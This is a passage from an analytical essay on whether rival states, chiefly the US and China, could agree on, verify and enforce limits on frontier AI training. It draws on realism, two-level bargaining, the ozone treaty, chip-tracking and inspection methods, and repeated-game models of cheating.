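Harari could answer that people don't feel connected enough to accept a world government. The article argues that facing crises together makes people feel connected, and that surveys show more and more of them identifying as world citizens. A 2016 GlobeScan poll for the BBC gives this some support. About half of respondents across 18 countries saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country, including 71% in China but only 30% in Germany. But national loyalty is not weak in China, so the answers are little guide to whether people would let foreigners outvote them.

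The federalists are right that good intentions don't change the incentives. But the authority they propose is harder to agree on than the rules it would enforce. If the United States and China can't accept a limit on training, they are unlikely to create a body that could impose one against their wishes. Even the American states that formed a federal government in 1789, which mostly shared a language and had recently won a war together, fought a civil war about seventy years later.

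States have other ways to make cheating less attractive, including inspections and penalties. They can also give up a little sovereignty on a single subject without creating a government for everything else.

### Whether competition for power can be escaped

Realists, a school of thought in international relations, doubt that any of this would last. Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that a desire for power is part of human nature, and that states define their interests in terms of power. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), instead attributed the pursuit of power to anarchy. Great powers can hurt each other, can't be sure of each other's intentions, and have no higher authority to protect them, so each is safest becoming as strong as it can. In either account, a powerful state would keep an AI rule only while it suited that state's interests.

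In early 2022, as Russia threatened to invade Ukraine, Harari argued against the belief that the "law of the jungle" can't change (*Yuval Noah Harari argues that what’s at stake in Ukraine*). He wrote that the first clear evidence of organised warfare is only 13,000 years old, and that war depends on conditions that change. Nuclear weapons have made war between superpowers suicidal. Wealth now comes more from knowledge, which invaders can't seize the way they could an oil field. Most leaders no longer think of war as glorious or inevitable. Since 1945, no foreign conqueror has wiped an internationally recognised country off the map. The Irish Times' *Yuval Noah Harari* reports that he attributes about 15% of all deaths in ancient agricultural societies to violence.

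A realist can accept much of this. Mearsheimer also thinks nuclear weapons discourage great powers from fighting each other, but he expects them to keep competing. In *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, Mann counts military power as one of four sources of power, with ideological, political and economic power. States could fight fewer wars and compete just as hard through the other three, including through AI. The decline of war is also disputed. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no long-term fall in how readily states go to war.

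In *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux warns against confusing the realist claim that states generally pursue power with the claim that they should, and accuses Mearsheimer of doing so when discussing Russia. If leaders take realism as advice, their behaviour will seem to confirm it as a description.

Harari wrote in 2022 that the first sign of a return to the jungle would be a sharp rise in military spending at the expense of everything else. Governments were then spending about 6.5% of their budgets on their armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), gives an average of 6.9% for 2025, slightly less than the 7.0% of 2024. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, its eleventh yearly rise in a row.

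| | Change in military spending after inflation, 2016–25 | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | +41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| United States | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Japan | +61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Much of the increase in military spending came from economic growth. If countries had spent the same share of GDP in 2025 as in 2016, they would have spent about $2,540 billion, roughly $350 billion below the actual total. According to SIPRI, the 2.5% share is the highest since 2009, but the rise isn't the sharp shift away from schools and hospitals that Harari described. The shift has been much larger in some countries. Russia spent a fifth of its government budget on its military in 2025, and Ukraine's military spending equalled 40% of its GDP.

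World military spending rose by only 2.9% in 2025, mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Outside the United States, it rose by 9.2%. This counts against Harari's argument, though the figures still look more like rearmament in regions where states feel threatened than a general return to lawless competition between states.

The two leading states in AI have not raised the share of GDP they spend on their armed forces, but two states could pass Harari's test this way and still compete fiercely over AI. China's share stayed the same, yet its economy grew so much that its neighbours now face a military with 62% more money. Most of the spending on the AI race also appears in the accounts of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and SIPRI doesn't count it as military spending.

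### Limits set by outsiders

Many nationalists would object to common rules even if the rules worked, because they don't want outsiders to limit what their country does. At the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain superintelligence, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also said the technology was almost entirely good but had some bad elements, which called for great care. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence at the summit, according to the Chinese foreign ministry.

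These positions can be consistent. A president might refuse to let an international agency regulate American companies but agree with China on a few limits that both countries enforce themselves. The United States already accepts many common rules of this kind. It ratified an international convention on civil aviation in 1946, for example, and American airlines benefit from being able to land abroad under familiar safety rules.

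The objection is strongest when an international body can expand its own powers, because voters would then get something different from what they consented to. A treaty can avoid this by listing exactly what it forbids and letting members leave after giving notice. But the easier it is to leave, the less other countries can rely on a member's promise to comply.

Some nationalists go further and think strong countries shouldn't accept equal rules at all. In a *Financial Times* essay summarised by The Knowledge, Harari describes Trump's ideal as a "mosaic of fortresses" in which the weak avoid conflict by doing what the strong demand. Harari told Klein that such a world would force every nation to arm itself, and nobody would feel safer, because leaders often misjudge who is strong. Putin, for example, expected to crush Ukraine in 48 hours. This is a good reply to a patriot who wants safety,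 but it is less persuasive to one who wants dominance and accepts the risk.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

A leader who wants common rules has to negotiate them with foreign governments and win approval for them from a legislature, party or coalition at home. Robert Putnam, a political scientist, called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He called the deals that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

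Suppose a scale measures limits on AI training, from 0 for no limit to 10 for a complete halt. The US Senate would approve anything up to 4, and China's leaders could get support for anything from 3 to 8, so a deal between 3 and 4 is possible. If a newly elected Senate won't go above 2, no deal is possible, even if both presidents still want one.

A smaller win-set can also help a negotiator. If the Senate's maximum were exactly 3, American negotiators could truthfully tell China that they had nothing more to offer, and China would have to accept 3 or get no deal. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home. China's leaders face no competitive national elections, but they still depend on the party, the army and companies to carry out a promise.

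A leader may also break a promise without meaning to. Woodrow Wilson helped create the League of Nations in 1919, but the Senate rejected the treaty that would have made the United States a member. In the final vote, in March 1920, the treaty fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

Foreign pressure sometimes makes an agreement easier to accept at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that each government had a faction that already wanted its country's part of the deal but hadn't been strong enough to win by itself. An AI agreement could help American and Chinese officials who already want stricter testing in the same way.

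### What voters tell pollsters

Surveys show wide support for rules on AI, including international ones, but few measure what people would give up for them. Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. When asked who should regulate AI, 76% supported international laws. The question didn't mention a rival, a treaty or a downside, so people could agree without choosing between safety and national advantage.

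In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. But about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a politician could cite the survey for or against a slowdown.

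The closest test of support for a deal with China is a much older survey. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantage. They also asked whether it should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. On average people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to one hardly predicted their answers to the other. People who had first read about the risks of a race favoured cooperation over military investment. Opinions may have changed since ChatGPT, but the questions were better worded than those in most later surveys because they specified both the rival and what the United States might have to sacrifice.

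Low trust in foreign governments could also be an obstacle. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Many people who want common rules may therefore want their own country to check that the others are obeying them.

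### How the ozone agreement won support

The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows how a national interest can lead to common rules. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs spread throughout the atmosphere, so no country could protect its ozone by itself. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

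American companies had opposed further controls, but in 1986 the main industry group supported international limits. The companies expected Washington to restrict CFCs anyway and wanted foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. DuPont, the largest producer, also hoped to sell substitutes. In Putnam's terms, the threat of a national law had enlarged the American win-set. Some members of Ronald Reagan's government still objected, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan backed the treaty, which at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Senate approved it 83 to 0.

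The American government's estimates explain much of this support. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Only the United States follows it | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had joined. In this case Harari's argument did not depend on trust, because obeying the rule was in the American interest whatever other countries did.

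Few AI rules offer countries as much benefit for as little sacrifice as the ozone rules did. A country that stopped dangerous training alone would still face danger from foreign laboratories and might lose its lead. A chemical company could replace CFCs with another product, but an AI company that gives up its most powerful models may have nothing equally profitable to sell. The ozone case therefore suggests that nationalists can accept common rules, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on frontier AI.

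### Keeping a promise after the next election

The people who negotiated the Montreal Protocol couldn't expect to see its full results. UN-backed scientists predicted in 2022 that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. A government can take steps to stop its successors from abandoning such a long project.

One is to have the legislature ratify the agreement. In 2016 Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without asking the Senate. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again, effective January 2026. Ratification shows other countries that a promise has wider support, but it doesn't always prevent withdrawal. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on land-based missiles by 93 votes to 5, but in 2019 Trump accused Russia of cheating and withdrew without asking the Senate.

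A domestic law can be harder to undo, because a president can't repeal it alone. In 2020 Trump signed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. American manufacturers supported it because they were already making alternatives. Two years later the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the same chemicals.

Independent bodies make it harder to weaken a rule quietly. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends limits on emissions years in advance, and a government that sets a different limit has to explain why. It can still ignore the advice, but voters will know it has. A similar body for AI would need its own experts and computing power, or it would have to rely on the companies whose models it was judging.

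Scheduled reviews let states change a rule without negotiating a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members can then speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision also binds members who voted against it. Members used this power in 1990 to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Majority voting on faster cuts gives members a little of the federal power that One World Trust wants, within limits that national legislatures approved in advance.

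States could ratify a ban on dangerous training runs in the same way and let a review lower the amount of computing power that counts as dangerous. But four years between reviews would be far too long, because at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the computing power needed for a given model would fall to one sixty-fourth in that time. With a review every six months, it would fall by about 40% between reviews. The voting rule would have to change too, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI. Giving each a veto would make the review easier to accept, but would also let either country keep an outdated limit in place.

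## How rivals could check each other's compliance

A government can ratify a ban on dangerous training runs and then break it in secret, so other governments will want verification, a way to check that it is keeping its word. A country with nothing to hide could let foreign inspectors in, but rival states have rarely agreed to inspections, even when an arms race was costing all of them a great deal.

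Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the rarity of arms control to a conflict between transparency and security. An inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state easier to attack. Inspectors searching a base for banned missiles, for example, also learn how well it is guarded. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no banned weapons to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. Other countries were never reassured that Iraq was complying, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without them. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count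 without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman also give a formula for when a deal can survive without inspections. Suppose a secret effort to arm costs *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period. If it doesn't succeed, the rival detects it with probability τ. *G* is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being caught, and *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together, which is the most it can offer as a reward for good behaviour. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, a deal is possible if

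(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

If *S* is 20, *k* is 1 and λ is one tenth, a prize of 50 requires only an 11% chance of detection, which spies and satellites might provide. A prize of 200 requires a 94% chance. Above 210, even certain detection isn't enough, because the effort may succeed before anyone can respond. A decisive advantage in AI would be a very large prize, so a limit on the race would need unusually good checks.

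Inspections raise τ, but the inspecting side also learns from them how to win a war, which gives it a reason to abandon the deal. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

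Better verification methods can make more deals possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to bring about the 1987 treaty on land-based missiles.

### Why models are harder to check than missiles, and chips easier

Inspectors can count missiles, and a country needs a factory to make more. But a trained AI model is a file, so a government could delete one copy in front of the inspectors and keep another on a few hard drives in a safe.

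Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology affect the prospects for arms control. Inspectors have to see more when outsiders can't easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and they learn more secrets when the technology is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI poses both problems. A data centre training a banned model looks the same from outside as one training a permitted model, and its machines may also hold bank records or a company's most valuable software.

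The hardware is easier to check. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Large data centres also use enough electricity to be noticeable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts. Most proposals therefore start by checking the chips and work towards checking the models.

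### Declaring chips and sites

Suppose the United States and China required each other to declare any training run above a certain amount of computing in advance, and to let the other side monitor it. Checking such a rule involves four questions, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

- Did the declared work really happen as the owner claims?
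- Does that work obey the rules?
- Are the declared data centres doing any other large-scale work?
- Are there data centres that nobody has declared?

A state that wants to cheat will do so in whatever way inspectors are least able to detect, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part.

Each country would begin by listing its chips, their owners and their locations. The two governments have no such shared register. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how much outsiders can find out without one. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings housing the chips for only 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

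A government can declare only what it knows, and Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* warns that American and Chinese companies don't yet give their governments the information that even the new incident channel needs. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the supervision of AI among several agencies.

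An enemy could also use the list to find buildings to attack, which matters if rivals are already threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Confirming the inventory

Inspectors would then visit the sites and compare the chips with the list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. To keep the list accurate, inspectors could track random samples of new chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. This is still a proposal, though the small number of factories makes it plausible.

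Inspectors don't have to examine everything. Suppose 20 of 1,000 declared racks of chips are breaking the rule and inspectors check 100 at random. The chance that they miss the first bad rack is 900/1,000. If they miss it, the chance that they miss the second is 899/999, and so on down to 881/981 for the twentieth. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of missing all 20, so the inspectors have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

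| Racks inspected | 20 bad racks among 1,000 declared | The same 20 racks at an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 0% |
| 100 | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 99% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows why a complete inventory matters more than a high sampling rate. If inspectors have an 88% chance of catching a violation at a declared site and other methods have a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a state that wants to cheat would do better to build a hidden site. Doubling the number of inspections at declared sites would leave the chance of catching that state at 30%.

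The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad rack they inspect. If they recognise only half, inspecting 100 racks gives them about a 64% chance of finding one, instead of 88%. A rack that is training a banned model looks like any other, so inspectors need a way to find out what its chips are doing.

### Checking what the chips are doing

#### People

Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies require no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates gathering intelligence from people as highly feasible in less than a year. Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people know about them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be 94%. For a team of 20, it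 would be 18%. A government could choose a small team for its loyalty, and this will get easier as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues therefore want technical checks as well.

#### Devices beside the chips

Power meters can show that a data centre is doing more work than its owner has declared. If the declared training should need 100 megawatts and the site draws 130, the site is probably running something else as well. Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin of error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough for what Baker and colleagues would call large-scale development.

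Network taps record the data that machines send each other. They would collect far too much to keep in full, since a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less. One solution is to keep random samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another, which is to keep a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. The design is only an outline so far, and it doesn't address undeclared data centres.

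Inspectors can also repeat random parts of a training run on their own chips to see if they get the same result, a check that has no equivalent for missile tests. But a cheat may be able to invent records that pass this check, and researchers are still working on tests to catch such fakes.

Some of this equipment has reached the prototype stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its checks on racks of H100 servers and publish the failures. Both accounts come from the companies building the equipment, and racks are far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might need a device for every chip, so millions would have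 to be made and installed. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

#### The chips themselves

A chip could keep a signed record of its own work. It would need secure boot, a feature that lets it run only approved system software, so that its owner couldn't switch the record off. Versions of this technology already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But they have often proved insecure. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own products of this kind and those of its competitor AMD. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, so they might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

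Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms, but it is still a forecast about technology that nobody has tested against a hostile government. Early funding was also small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of hardware proposals, and expected another $2–10 million for a wider range of work announced in 2025.

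### Protecting secrets

A network tap installed to check compliance in a Chinese data centre could also be an effective American spying device. To prevent this, the two countries could agree on a simple public design for the taps, take apart a random sample of them, and keep them off the internet.

Two rival countries could analyse training records in a small data centre that they guard together. The inspectors would supply and secure the chips, so they would know that nobody had faked the result. The inspected country would control the doors and cables, so it would know how much information left the building. Only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" would come out. A thousand verdicts would take up 125 bytes, far too little to contain a copy of a large model, which can take up a terabyte or more. Harack and colleagues include a jointly verified data centre in their main scheme, but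 the two countries would still have to build it.

This would greatly reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, but a one-word verdict may not satisfy a suspicious legislature. *Proving the Negative* predicts that these problems will make each other worse. Better AI would help inspectors detect cheating, but also work out other secrets from the same records. If the inspected country responded by releasing less, more doubt would remain, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access.

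The United States and China are more likely to trust verification equipment that they have developed together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers consider how to organise this joint research. They stress that the available methods vary in maturity and still need testing.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first part of the system to fail. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only need to search for those that already existed when the agreement began. But Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Chips already smuggled into China would be an obvious first choice for anyone trying to cheat.

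Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones, and a government could put a larger one underground with its own power supply, such as a reactor like those on aircraft carriers, which can produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

A government could also divide a training run between several sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical with little loss of efficiency. Six buildings with 5,000 chips each would draw about 6.5 megawatts apiece, so satellites might miss all of them. But every extra building needs guards, technicians and suppliers who might talk. If each of the six had an independent 20% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 74% chance of finding at least one.

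Many proposals include challenge inspections, which would let inspectors visit a suspicious building at short notice. Other countries that host advanced chips would also have to allow these inspections, or a state that wanted to cheat could rent the chips it needed abroad.

### What happens as training becomes more efficient

As training becomes more efficient, anyone cheating can train the same model at a smaller site. The table applies Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability halves every eight months, starting from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes a 100-day training run on H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drawing 1.3 kilowatts.

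| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 28,900 | 38 MW |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 10,200 | 13 MW |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 4.7 MW |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 1.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 450 | 0.6 MW |

After about 15 months, the site's power use would fall below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect. After four years, the chips would fit in a large room. Newer chips would make the site even smaller.

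Lowering the legal limit would not help inspectors find these smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Satellite searches reach that point early, but tracking chips from the factory keeps working for longer because inspectors follow every chip, even if a cheat needs only a few.

Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to understand new systems and prepare defences before the systems spread, though they don't expect it to keep any particular capability out of reach forever. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or research into better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Limits on research would be even harder to verify,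 since researchers can test many ideas on a few chips and keep the results in their heads.

Limits on computing are better at preventing a rival from racing ahead than at permanently keeping a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. In the example, a cheat with 450 chips would get today's model four years late, which wouldn't bring a decisive advantage if everyone else had moved on. But if the model could help someone design a deadly virus, it would be just as dangerous in four years unless people had found a defence.

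### Promises that inspectors can hardly check

In November 2026, Bessent described an understanding on human control of military AI. Counting chips would do little to verify it. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

A drone that waits for a person's approval can look just like one that doesn't. The difference may be a software setting that soldiers could change after the inspectors left. To tell them apart reliably, inspectors would need to see the targeting software and the records of real operations, which are among an army's most closely guarded secrets. Even those records might not show whether an officer's approval was more than a formality.

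Incident reporting is somewhat easier to check. No government can prove that it has had no incidents, but if its AI agents break into a foreign hospital's computers, the hospital has its own evidence. An accident that stays inside one country's laboratories leaves no evidence abroad, so other governments would depend on spies or whistleblowers to learn of it.

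## What would keep states inside the rules

Inspectors may catch a government training a banned model, but no world police force will stop it. The other parties have to respond themselves, and the response a government expects has to be bad enough to deter it from breaking the rules.

The simplest response to a state that breaks the agreement is to stop keeping it too. In the payoff table for the AI race, a state that chooses only once always gains by racing. If it faces the same choice repeatedly, it also has to consider that its rival may respond by racing in every later round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this "the shadow of the future" in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

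### How long a cheat can stay hidden

Let *T* be a state's payoff in each period when it races and its rival holds back, *R* its payoff when both hold back, and *P* its payoff when both race. States value later payoffs less than present ones, so a payoff one period away is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now, where *d*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a state that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods before its rival finds out, and both then race forever.

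A state that keeps the agreement gets *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* in every later one, which adds up to (*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

*R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ,

which rearranges to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the original numbers (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1), the right-hand side is one third. If *d* is 0.9, restraint holds with a delay of up to 10 periods, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31. If cheating yields 10 instead of 4, the right-hand side rises to seven ninths and restraint holds only with a delay of up to 2 periods. With six-month periods, the maximum delay falls from five years to one.

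| Discount factor | Longest delay if cheating pays 4 | Longest delay if cheating pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 periods | 4 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 periods | 2 periods |
| 0.72 | 3 periods | 0 periods |

The last row shows what happens if the agreement might not survive. Suppose the discount factor would be 0.9 based on patience alone, but in each period there is a one-in-five chance that some new way of building AI makes the agreement pointless. The discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If cheating has a payoff of 10, the rival would have to respond before the cheating state had gained anything in order to deter it.

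Racing forever is a harsh response to cheating, especially if the alarm was false. If the rival discovers cheating after one period, a shorter spell of racing can be enough to deter it, and both sides could then return to restraint. With *d* at 0.9, one period of racing deters a state that would get 4 by cheating, and five periods deter one that would get 10.

### When there is no later round

This assumes that the rival can still hurt a state that cheats once the rival discovers the cheating. If the cheating state has used the delay to win a decisive advantage, the rival can't punish it in later rounds. The cheating state then gets *T* or more in every round, which is worth more than getting *R* in every round at any discount factor. Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it makes cheating more attractive, because the gains last as long as the punishment would have.

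Let *w* be the chance that the cheat wins a permanent advantage before its rival can respond, and let *V* be what the advantage is worth in each later period. If the attempt fails, both sides race and get *P*. Leaving out whatever the cheat gains during the delay, restraint is better only if

*w* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*V* − *P*).

The agreement holds as long as the chance of winning is no more than 22% if *V* is 10, or 2% if *V* is 100. Quick detection still matters, mainly because it gives the cheat less time to win.

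A known end date would make matters worse. If both governments were sure the race would end in 2030, neither would lose anything later by cheating in the last round. Each would expect the other to cheat then, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the present. This reasoning applies if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments fear a shared disaster enough to make it a stag hunt, they can hold back even in the last round, provided they trust each other. In practice nobody knows the date, which helps, but a government that became convinced the end was near would be tempted to cheat first.

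Retaliation alone therefore can't enforce a limit on frontier AI. Member states would have to stop a cheating state before it won, or ensure that each state gains more inside the agreement than outside it.

### Penalties that other countries will carry out

Racing also hurts the state that uses it as a punishment. Once a state has been caught cheating, both sides would do better to return to restraint, so a state that expects to be forgiven has little to fear from cheating. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty has to enforce itself. No member should gain by leaving or cheating, and the others must want to carry out the response they have threatened.

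Keeping states inside the rules gets harder as the number of countries grows. In a simple model of the kind Barrett uses, a precaution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If 100 countries take the precaution, each is better off by 390. But any one of them could save 10 and lose only 4 by dropping out, so countries keep leaving until three remain. None of those three will leave, because the other two would then each get only 8 for a cost of 10 and would drop out too.

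A trade penalty can hold the larger group together. A country gains 6 by dropping out, so it stays if leaving would lose it trade worth more than 6. If trade with each member is worth 0.1, the penalty is large enough once the group has more than 60 members. Outsiders then want to join too, whereas members want to leave if the group has fewer than 60.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone used a penalty of this kind. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and came into force only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so a country that stayed out faced losing a large market from the start.

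*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to get states to enforce AI safety standards. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforce them, rather than certifying companies. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell specialised chips to those countries. National regulators would deal with companies directly, so laboratories would not have to admit foreign officials.

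Every government would like the others to bear the cost of refusing to trade with uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after giving countries time to prepare. A country that kept buying from an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate, and countries that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to coordinate to do so.

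Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits countries, but governments decide which aircraft may land. The United States can bar the airlines of a country that doesn't meet the standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if the licences meet them. After a Russian airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai in 2015, Britain independently decided to stop flights to and from the airport.

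In the repeated game, a trade penalty gives inspectors more time to catch cheating. If a state that cheats loses an extra *F* in every period after its rival finds out, the bottom of the fraction becomes *T* − *P* + *F*. When the payoff from cheating is 10 and *d* is 0.9, a trade penalty of 4 lets the agreement survive a detection delay of five periods instead of two.

But trade penalties are weakest against the states that pose the greatest danger. Brazil would lose customers if it went without a certificate, but if China or the United States did so, many countries could have to choose between enforcing the requirement and keeping one of their largest trading partners. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. The proposal covers only civilian AI. Finally, a government that expected to win a decisive advantage would care little about losing exports in the meantime.

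Washington also has less left to threaten China with, because it already withholds its best chips. It could instead offer to relax its export controls in return for verified restraint, so that China would have something to lose by cheating. American critics would object that China could use the chips to race if the agreement collapsed. Putting the chips in monitored data centres would reduce that risk but not remove it.

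### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

Most states keep most of their treaties most of the time, even without serious penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states usually break rules because the text is unclear or because they lack the means to comply. On this view, advice and assistance improve compliance more than punishment does.

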